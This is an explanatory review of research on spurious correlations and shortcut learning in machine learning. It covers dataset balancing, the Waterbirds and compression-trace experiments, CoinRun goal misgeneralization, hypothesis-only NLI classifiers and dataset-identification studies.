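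In some tasks, every small combination of features can be balanced while the label remains learnable. If XOR is extended to three digits, with a label of 1 when the number of ones is odd, every digit and every pair is balanced, but the three digits together still determine the label. The deeper difficulty is that the size of a combination does not show whether it is a shortcut. Memorising the pair "very good" is a shortcut, whereas the pair of digits in two-digit XOR is the core feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's dataset, balancing only the spurious number would remove the shortcut and leave the XOR rule intact, but this requires knowing which number is spurious.

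Serrano and colleagues tested what happens to pairs in real datasets when someone balances the words. They gave each training example a weight, and chose the weights to make the labels as even as possible for thousands of words at once, 3,866 of them in SNLI. Besides SNLI they used QNLI, in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, in which it judges whether two questions mean the same. The figures are the average gap between a label's share among the examples with a given word or pair and its share under balance:

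| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The method made the words more balanced but the pairs less balanced. In a fourth dataset, MNLI, where the words were nearly balanced at the start, it made the words less balanced too.

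Language models fine-tuned on the reweighted SNLI and QQP were still significantly more accurate on test examples that carried the usual label for their words. This is unsurprising for SNLI, where reweighting had removed less than a third of the imbalance, but it also happened with QQP, where reweighting had removed more than two thirds. On QNLI, the language models no longer showed a significant difference, but small networks that Serrano and colleagues trained from scratch still did.

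Another weakness of reweighting is that it adds no new examples. To balance "nobody" in SNLI, each of the 13 examples that contain the word but aren't contradictions would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction that contains it. A network can memorise those 13 examples without learning anything about the word.

### Correlations worth learning

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balance would be undesirable even if someone achieved it. When they wrote, the sensible default answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was Joe Biden. The answer is Donald Trump if the conversation is about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. A dataset that paired the question equally often with each name would leave a model without a default answer. Balancing would also remove common-sense defaults, such as the assumption that people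 are happy to receive a gift. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to use as defaults.

This part of Schwartz and Stanovsky's case is less secure, because a default assumption can also mislead. They gave a fine-tuned model a review saying that a film, to the writer's "great surprise", was different from what the writer had expected. It was unclear from the sentence whether the writer liked the film, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. In such cases, Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have the model abstain or ask for more information. They also concede that a model could still learn that Biden was president in 2022 from a dataset that balances out the undated claim that he is president.

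Eisenstein offers a way to tell the two kinds of correlation apart. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The label counts for the two words can be identical, so deciding that a model should ignore "pizza" and use "amazing" requires knowledge of the language and the task.

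### Filtered benchmarks and stronger models

Schwartz and Stanovsky described the field at the time as an arms race. The makers of several benchmarks had used *adversarial filtering*, which removes questions that an existing model answers easily or replaces wrong answers that it easily rules out. Larger models then solved the new benchmarks, usually within a year or two. The best scores on three tests of common sense rose from 59% to 86% (SWAG), from 47% to 93% (HellaSwag) and from 79% to 90% (WinoGrande).

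*HellaSwag* (2019) proposed that benchmarks should evolve with models, and *WinoGrande* (2019) called for dynamic datasets in place of static ones. Models have kept solving new benchmarks since then. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a reasoning benchmark as solved once a model reached 80%, and found that models had solved nearly all those released before 2025.

Schwartz and Stanovsky took the rising scores as a sign that stronger models find subtler spurious correlations. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) similarly reported a score of 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". But scores would also rise if models were getting better at the intended task, and an in-distribution test cannot separate the two explanations. Later results make improvement at the task more plausible. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5%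 on WinoGrande with only a few examples in its prompt. Unless WinoGrande was in its training data, GPT-4 had little chance to learn the dataset's quirks. For this reason, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended using a few examples instead of a large training set.

### Balancing the features that the makers can name

Schwartz and Stanovsky state that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but deny that it can remove them all. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, had already answered the objection that no dataset can be perfect. Rogers argues that a sentiment classifier that handles negation and does not associate football fans with violence would be an improvement, and considers it achievable.

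In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used the z test to partly balance datasets. They listed features that should not decide the label, including single words, word pairs and the length of the hypothesis. A language model then wrote new examples, and a filter discarded those whose features had a high z for their label. At first the filter would have discarded about 85% of the output, so they retrained the generator to produce fewer such examples. Training on one of their datasets raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on a harder version of the SNLI test, which leaves out examples whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 90.5% to 88.1%, as one would expect if the model relied less on shortcuts.

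When the makers know the spurious feature, the XOR objection loses its force, because they can balance that feature and leave the others alone. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when this succeeds. Two conditions are sufficient for the best possible model:

- Among examples with the same label, the core features do not vary with the spurious feature.
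- Among examples with the same value of the spurious feature, the rest of the input, apart from the core features, carries no information about the label or the core features.

They tested this on handwritten digits with a band of red or blue noise whose colour was correlated with the label. Balancing the colour raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. They then added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, which breaks the second condition. When they balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was just 56%. In another test, the task was to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature was perceived gender. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the average of 84%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other, unbalanced attributes account for the gap.

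In language, a known feature may also be one that the model needs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast the name of a film's director, which a model can ignore, with the word "not", which it has to combine with the words around it. They tested an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, and a necessary one, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis, which matters to the label but doesn't determine it on its own.

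For each feature, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on examples from one group, such as those with high overlap, with equal label counts, and tested it on the other group. The exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy. But models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. High-overlap examples may only require recognizing that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same, while low-overlap ones may require the knowledge that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels does not supply that knowledge, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that such cases need more examples of the rarer patterns, or larger models.

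## Experiments that plant or isolate a spurious feature

Schrouff and colleagues could only guess why a gap remained between the groups of celebrity photographs after balancing. Such doubts often arise with natural datasets, because one spurious feature occurs alongside many others. Researchers can avoid most of these doubts by adding the spurious feature themselves.

In a typical experiment, researchers add a feature to the training examples and decide how often it agrees with the label. They train a model on these examples and test it on out-of-distribution data. They then repeat this with a stronger, weaker or no link between the feature and the label, keeping the network and the training method the same. If the trained models differ consistently, the planted link is the cause. The run without a link is an important control because it shows how hard the test is for a model that had no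 shortcut to learn.

### Waterbirds

The standard dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, with its birds pasted onto land and water scenes. Sagawa and colleagues built it from CUB, a collection of bird photographs that records the species and exact outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds are pictures of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

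| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird have the unusual background, to give enough of these pictures to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set, so the average describes an in-distribution test. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the average, so the ordinarily trained network's 40% error rate on them lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

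The size of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on how the network is trained. Ordinary training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group after 300 passes through the training data. After a single pass, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the zero that a network would score by using only the background. This fits the XOR theorem, in which a network learns the spurious feature first. Class sizes may also explain part of the low worst-group accuracy, because more than three quarters of the training birds are landbirds and a network that has learned little will tend to predict "landbird". With a heavy penalty on large weights, ordinary training gave 95.7% on average and 21.3% in the worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), it gave 98.1% and 70.7%. Across these four results,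 average accuracy varies by about 4 points and worst-group accuracy by 64.

Similar gaps occur in datasets without a planted feature. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. On MultiNLI, where words such as "nobody" and "never" are associated with contradictions, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. These tests didn't vary the correlation, so they don't establish how much of the gap it caused, but they make it unlikely that the Waterbirds result comes only from cut-and-paste artefacts.

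In other ways, Waterbirds is much tidier than real data. It has one known spurious feature with two values, and apart from the label, nothing about a bird affects which background it gets. In real photographs, a bird on open water is probably also farther away, in different light and in a different pose. The validation set, used to choose training settings, has an equal mix of backgrounds for each kind of bird. A random split of real data would give a skewed validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues warn would make choosing settings harder.

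The groups also vary internally. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a moderate change in the mix of species within a minority group noticeably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most methods designed to raise it. With so few images of waterbirds on land, a network may learn to recognize a few species there without learning to ignore the background.

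### Traces of image compression

Some spurious features are practically invisible to people, unlike a forest behind a gull. Cameras and websites usually store photographs as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. The quality setting determines how much detail is lost, and the chroma subsampling setting determines whether the file stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Both settings leave faint traces in the pixels. If photographs of one category tend to come from similar sources, these traces can help predict the label.

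Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured this link in ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and in ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 categories. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of photographs, k is the number of categories or of compression settings, whichever is smaller, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts are from those expected if category and compression setting were independent. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. For comparison, the four group sizes in Waterbirds give a V of 0.87.

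Chance probably accounts for part of both ImageNet values. With so many categories, the uncorrected formula would give about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k even if compression were unrelated to content. The measured values are well above that, so the links are real, though weak.

Across four network designs, models trained on ImageNet-21k carried more information about compression than models trained on ImageNet-1k, and compression interfered more with their classifications. But the two datasets also differ in size and categories, and the training procedures differed slightly, so this comparison alone cannot show that the stronger link was responsible.

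To test the cause directly, Stojnić and colleagues planted a link between compression and category in ImageNet-1k. They combined 11 quality levels with two kinds of chroma subsampling to make 22 compression labels, and randomly assigned one label to each of the 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every photograph, using its category's label with probability p and a random label otherwise. V is then roughly equal to p, so they could set the strength of the link anywhere from 0 to 1. Each label covered about 45 categories, so compression could narrow down a photograph's category but not identify it.

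They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on each version and measured three things:

- *How much the network records about compression.* A simple linear classifier tries to read the compression setting from the network's internal features.
- *How well the network recognises content.* It labels a test photograph by finding the training photographs with the most similar features.
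- *How far compression distracts it.* In one condition, the training photographs of the correct category share the test photograph's compression and all others differ. In the other condition, the wrong categories share it. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy, and a network that ignored compression would score zero.

Without a link, the linear classifier did little better than chance at identifying the compression setting. It did better with a network trained on the original ImageNet-1k, so even the weak natural link seems to affect what the network learns. As the planted link grew stronger, the classifier identified the setting more accurately and the distraction score rose. Accuracy on the original test photographs barely changed while the link was weak, then fell significantly as it became strong.

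When the researchers compressed the test photographs by the same scheme as the training photographs, accuracy instead rose with the strength of the link, because the network could use the cue again. Anyone relying on this in-distribution test would have chosen the network that depended most on compression.

The networks also became better at recording traces that the experiment had not linked to the labels, including resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to attend to low-level traces in general. They found similar results with two vision transformers, a different type of network, and when they used 13 degrees of resizing instead of compression. In another version, only some categories had their own compression label, but every photograph in those categories had that label. This seemed to affect the networks more than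 a partial link across all categories.

A comparison of the ResNet-50's layers suggests that the shortcut forms in the deeper ones. All the trained networks detected compression in their early layers. In the network trained on the original photographs, information about compression decreased in the deeper layers, while in the one trained with a strong link between compression and label, it kept increasing.

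### Camera settings in web photographs

The second test used photographs from LAION, a collection of billions of web images with captions. About 40 million images in one version, Re-LAION-2B, still include the camera settings in their metadata. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that settings varied with the topic. For example, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

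They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. A random sample kept the natural link between topics and camera settings, with a V of 0.255. To strengthen the link, they kept only images from the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which raised V to 0.396. To weaken it, they cut every topic within a combination down to the size of the rarest one, which lowered V to 0.166. V also depends on the number of categories, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet.

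Networks trained to match images with captions were consistently more distracted by camera type after training on the subset with the strongest link, and they were also worst at recognising content. The subset with the weakest link gave the best recognition and tended to give the least distraction. How well the linear classifier predicted the settings showed no clear pattern. All three subsets had the same number of images, so size does not explain the differences. But this manipulation was less controlled than recompressing files, because choosing images by topic also changed how common each topic was. Topics that were common in one subset were generally common in the others, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

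### Changes that reduced the sensitivity

Networks often train on randomly altered copies of their pictures, which is called *data augmentation*. Stojnić and colleagues' standard procedure already included some alterations, and removing any of them commonly made the network more sensitive to the traces. Adding blur reduced the effect of compression and resizing but did little to reduce the effect of camera traces. Combining colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale reduced both effects.

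They also tried a repair after training, which adds one linear layer to the finished network. A classifier tries to read the compression setting from the layer's output, while the layer trains to make this impossible and to stay close to the original features. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k, the results were as follows, with distraction in percentage points:

| Method | Compression setting read correctly | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera | Accuracy on content |
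|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| With colour changes, blur and greyscale | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| With the added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| With both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Even with both methods, the compression setting could be predicted more often than the 17% expected from random guessing, so some information about it remained. The methods lowered accuracy on the main task by at most 1.7 points. The added layer was trained only on compression, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and cameras.

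The extra augmentations also raised accuracy on three out-of-distribution tests, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches, from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings and other renditions, and from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photographs. Ignoring compression may not explain all of these gains, because a network trained on greyscale pictures has an advantage with sketches.

Replacing the photographs with generated ones did not remove the traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. Distraction was 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, about as high as after training on real photographs. The generator had presumably learned to imitate the traces in its training data. Sensitivity to the traces did help with one task, as networks trained with a strong planted link were noticeably better at telling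 generated images from real ones.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a feature in text by tying the grammatical structure of sentences to their subject area, then fine-tuned language models on those sentences. Their 21,606 training examples contained facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, such as the country a city lies in or the genre of a book. Each of 17 types of fact had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, sentences linking a place to its country stated that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. The wording was deliberately vague so that it would not reveal the type of fact.

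They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models, at three sizes: 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The models had already trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of other text. In the in-domain test, a sentence kept the structure that went with its type of fact in training. In the cross-domain test, it had the structure of another type, so a city and its country might appear in a sentence built like those about genres. Each test also came in several wordings. The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models, in-domain first and cross-domain second:

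| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words in the same structure | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

With the training wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the structure belonged to another type of fact, and it fell most for the largest model. As model size increased, accuracy on in-domain paraphrases rose from 53% to 84%, but accuracy on cross-domain paraphrases did not improve steadily.

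Replacing words with antonyms reverses the meaning of the sentence, so a model that understood it should no longer give the usual answer, but the models still gave it at least 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24% or less when random words filled the same structure, so the models did not rely on structure alone.

The vague wording makes these results harder to interpret. A sentence that only associates a novelist with something could end with a birthplace, an occupation or a native language, and the sentence's structure may be the only sign of which one is correct in the training data. To that extent, using the structure was the right solution to the training task. The training data also contained no counterexamples, such as a fact about a country in the structure used for genres. The experiment shows that a few thousand sentences per subject area can teach a pretrained model a strong link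 between structure and subject, but not how the model would respond to a weaker link.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for such links in released models, using prompt templates from a public instruction dataset. When they replaced words with synonyms in a test of sentiment classification, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o was trained on that dataset. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. A template that works for a given question will usually still work when words are replaced with synonyms, so this procedure would produce a gap even if sentence structure played no part.

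### Identical training with new random seeds

Another way to isolate a cause is to train the same kind of model on the same data many times and change only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for image recognition, medical imaging, language, health records and genetics. They then compared the models on stress tests, each of which checks a particular property that ordinary test accuracy does not measure.

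If the data force every model to learn the shortcut, all of them should do about equally badly on a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural mismatch between training and use from underspecification, which would make stress-test scores differ from seed to seed. In that case, the same data can also produce a better model.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. Their accuracy on the standard test was practically the same, but it varied far more between seeds on test images with added blur, pixelation or other damage, for some kinds of damage by orders of magnitude. A network that did well with one kind of damage did not necessarily do well with another. The same pattern appeared in larger models first trained on 300 million images,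 even though their seeds differed only during fine-tuning.

Models trained with different random seeds to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina gave similar results on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Models for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied with the seed. In language tasks, the seed affected how strongly a model relied on links between gender and occupation. In models that predict kidney injury from health records, it affected how much they relied on signs of how the hospital operates rather than on the patient's physiology.

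Because the data and code were the same, these differences must come from chance events in training. They don't show which feature each image classifier used. Finding that out requires a stress test that varies one feature at a time, as the experiments with planted features do.

### A coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun experiments apply the same idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they want, but in the original game the coin is always at the far right. An agent can therefore earn full reward either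 by looking for the coin or by always moving right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal, and they distinguish it from cases where the skills themselves fail.

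They then varied how often they placed the coin at random during training. Random placement in 2% of the levels (2,000 out of 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different training algorithm and a pool of nearly 100 million levels. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level again ignored it when it was elsewhere. But agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level found coins throughout the level. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of dataset size, but a thousand times as many levels did not prevent the shortcut when the coin was always in the same place.

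Measuring the failure takes care because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected it in 59% of the random-coin levels, compared with a baseline of 55.5% for collecting it in passing. The small difference may only reflect better skill at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues checked the same point by making the coin invisible, and the agent's rewards hardly changed.

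The coin in the training levels stood next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than to always move right. To tell these two shortcuts apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different shortcut from the same training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

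A small share of counterexamples did not always stop a model from using a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

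The 2% of counterexamples in CoinRun also did more to prevent shortcut learning than the 5% in Waterbirds. One plausible reason is that the coin is easy to see and going to it earns the reward in every level, whereas some birds are hard to identify. It may also be harder for an agent to memorise a sequence of moves for each of 2,000 exceptional levels than for a classifier to memorise 56 pictures.

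### From planted features to natural ones

Experiments with planted features show how a model responds to a link of a given strength, but natural links may be much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues saw a clear loss of accuracy only when the planted link was far stronger than the one they measured in ImageNet-1k (V = 0.047). At the natural strength, compression made a difference of a few percentage points, even in a test designed to provoke one. However, a real dataset can contain hundreds of weak links, and an experiment with one planted feature does not measure their combined effect.

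Researchers also tend to choose experiments in which the model is likely to fail. Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They suggest taking many features that stay fixed during training, varying each one in a test and counting how often the model goes wrong.

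Natural features are harder to vary one at a time. A researcher can recompress a photograph without changing what it shows, but a long focal length leaves traces in the pixels and also changes how the scene looks. In a photograph of a football match, it brings distant players close and blurs the crowd behind them. Removing the traces would leave those visible differences, and removing the differences too could take away part of what makes the picture recognisable as football.

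An experimenter who plants or isolates a spurious feature knows in advance which feature to test, but someone who inherits a dataset may not think to look for one that people can't see.

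## Studies of existing datasets and hospital systems

Researchers who inherit a dataset have to search for its spurious features, and their findings can support claims of different strength. A feature is *present* in the data if it correlates with the label. A model *encodes* the feature if someone can read it from the model's internal features. The model *uses* the feature if changing only that feature changes the model's answers. The compression experiments used a linear classifier to test whether the networks encoded the traces, and the distraction score to test whether they used them. Many studies of existing datasets establish only that a feature is present.

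### Classifiers that see half of the question

One way to search for shortcuts is to withhold a part of the input that the task requires. In SNLI, judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis requires reading both, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It did far better than this baseline on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts.

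To find the telltale words, they scored each word w for each label y by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

The score is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. With raw counts, rare words would top the list. If the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, scores ln 3, or 1.10. "Nobody" occurs in more than 2,300 contradictions but scores only 1.09, because it also occurs in a few other examples. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which lowers the rare word's score to about 0.03 but the score for "nobody" only to 1.02.

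The top words suggest how the crowd workers saved effort. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added details that the premise left open, using words such as "tall", "sad", "popular" and "because". Contradictions often contained negations such as "nobody" and "nothing", or the word "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs.

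Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Workers seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Some habits probably came from the instructions, which gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and a neutral sentence about puppies running to catch a stick.

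Gururangan and colleagues then tested networks that read both sentences. The last three rows of the table give the results for the best of them:

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Classifier that sees only the hypothesis | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Network that sees both sentences | 86.5% | 77.0% |
| Same network, examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right | 93.4% | 87.6% |
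| Same network, examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The gap of more than 20 points between the last two rows is evidence that the network used the clues, but not proof, because examples without an easy clue may also be harder in other ways. The network must also have used the premise, or it could not have classified most of the examples in the last row correctly.

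The problem extends beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten inference datasets.

A model given both sentences may score hardly higher than one given only the hypothesis because the test is very hard, even if the hypothesis contains no strong clues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose writers tried, in several rounds, to fool existing models. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 71.3% on the first round with both sentences and 51.0% with the hypothesis alone. On the second round, the scores were 43.3% and 42.6%. The same training gave about 86% on MultiNLI, so the low scores were due to the difficulty of the test rather than poor training data. A dataset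 with a low hypothesis-only score can still contain shortcuts. For example, a model might rely on the number of words that the two sentences share, which a classifier given only one of them can't detect.

### Naming the collection a picture came from

Researchers can also test for differences between whole datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 popular image datasets a picture came from. With 1,000 training pictures from each, it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added pictures. Differences in subject matter explained only part of this. When they cut out only the cars from five datasets, the classifier still named the source of 61%, against 20% for guessing. One dataset favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars.

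Classifiers trained on these differing datasets performed poorly on new data. On average, those trained to identify pictures containing a car scored 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others, by a measure that counts both missed cars and false alarms. Part of the problem was the pictures without the object. When Torralba and Efros kept a dataset's own positive examples but took the negative ones from six datasets, detection performance fell by about 20% for three of them. The detectors had learned to separate cars or people from the other contents of their own dataset, which is easier than finding them in any picture.

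Later collections are thousands of times larger. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million from the web) and DataComp (1 billion from the web). A network trained on a million pictures from each identified which collection new pictures came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the labelled training pictures. Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, the network's accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%.

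As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three parts. A network could memorise which part each training picture belonged to if there were not too many pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new pictures. The network learned these differences more easily with more data. With 10,000 training pictures per collection, it scored 72.4%.

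It is less clear what the differences are. Liu and He suspected that the network was using low-level traces, such as those left by compression, so they degraded all the pictures. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, so they concluded that the network used more than these traces.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) disputes this conclusion. The original pictures differ in size from one collection to another, and resizing them to the same format leaves traces that depend on the original size. To show that networks use these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou fed three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures that measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures measured 640 by 640 pixels, a size at which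 CC pictures are more common, the networks assigned about half to CC. When the researchers shrank every picture to half the usual format and enlarged it again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

They also trained networks on only the difference between each picture and a resized copy, and accuracy rose to 88–89%. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because resizing loses the most detail at sharp edges, so the difference images still contain the outlines of objects.

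Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels, to measure differences in content alone. They sorted its features into three clusters without using information about which collection each picture came from. The best match between clusters and collections was right for 47% of the pictures, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, whereas a linear classifier trained on the same features to identify the collection scored 67%. They also compared DataComp pictures with artificially sharpened enlargements of the same pictures. The linear classifier distinguished the two versions with 77% accuracy, while clustering scored 50%, no better than chance. DINOv2's features therefore contain information about resolution but do not group pictures mainly by it.

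Clustering finds the largest differences among pictures, so it can miss a real difference in content that is small compared with the variety inside each collection. The 47% therefore suggests that the collections differ in content, but it may understate how much. The clusters had recognisable themes, with people and clothing in CC, products in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC. Liu and He's volunteers had also mentioned white backgrounds and products as signs of DataComp. Resolution probably explains much of the networks' advantage over people, but the collections also seem to differ in what they show.

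### Fingerprints in filtered web text

Language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after developers have extracted the text, removed duplicates and filtered out poor pages. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether differences in this processing make the resulting datasets distinguishable. They trained a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from. On C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which were filtered similarly, its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five datasets, its accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. Two machine-learning researchers who tried to separate C4 from FineWeb averaged 63%, while the model scored 88%.

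To find out what set C4 and FineWeb apart, Mansour and Heckel changed the text of both and trained the classifier again:

| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model, sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with little or no formatting | 66.0% |
| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

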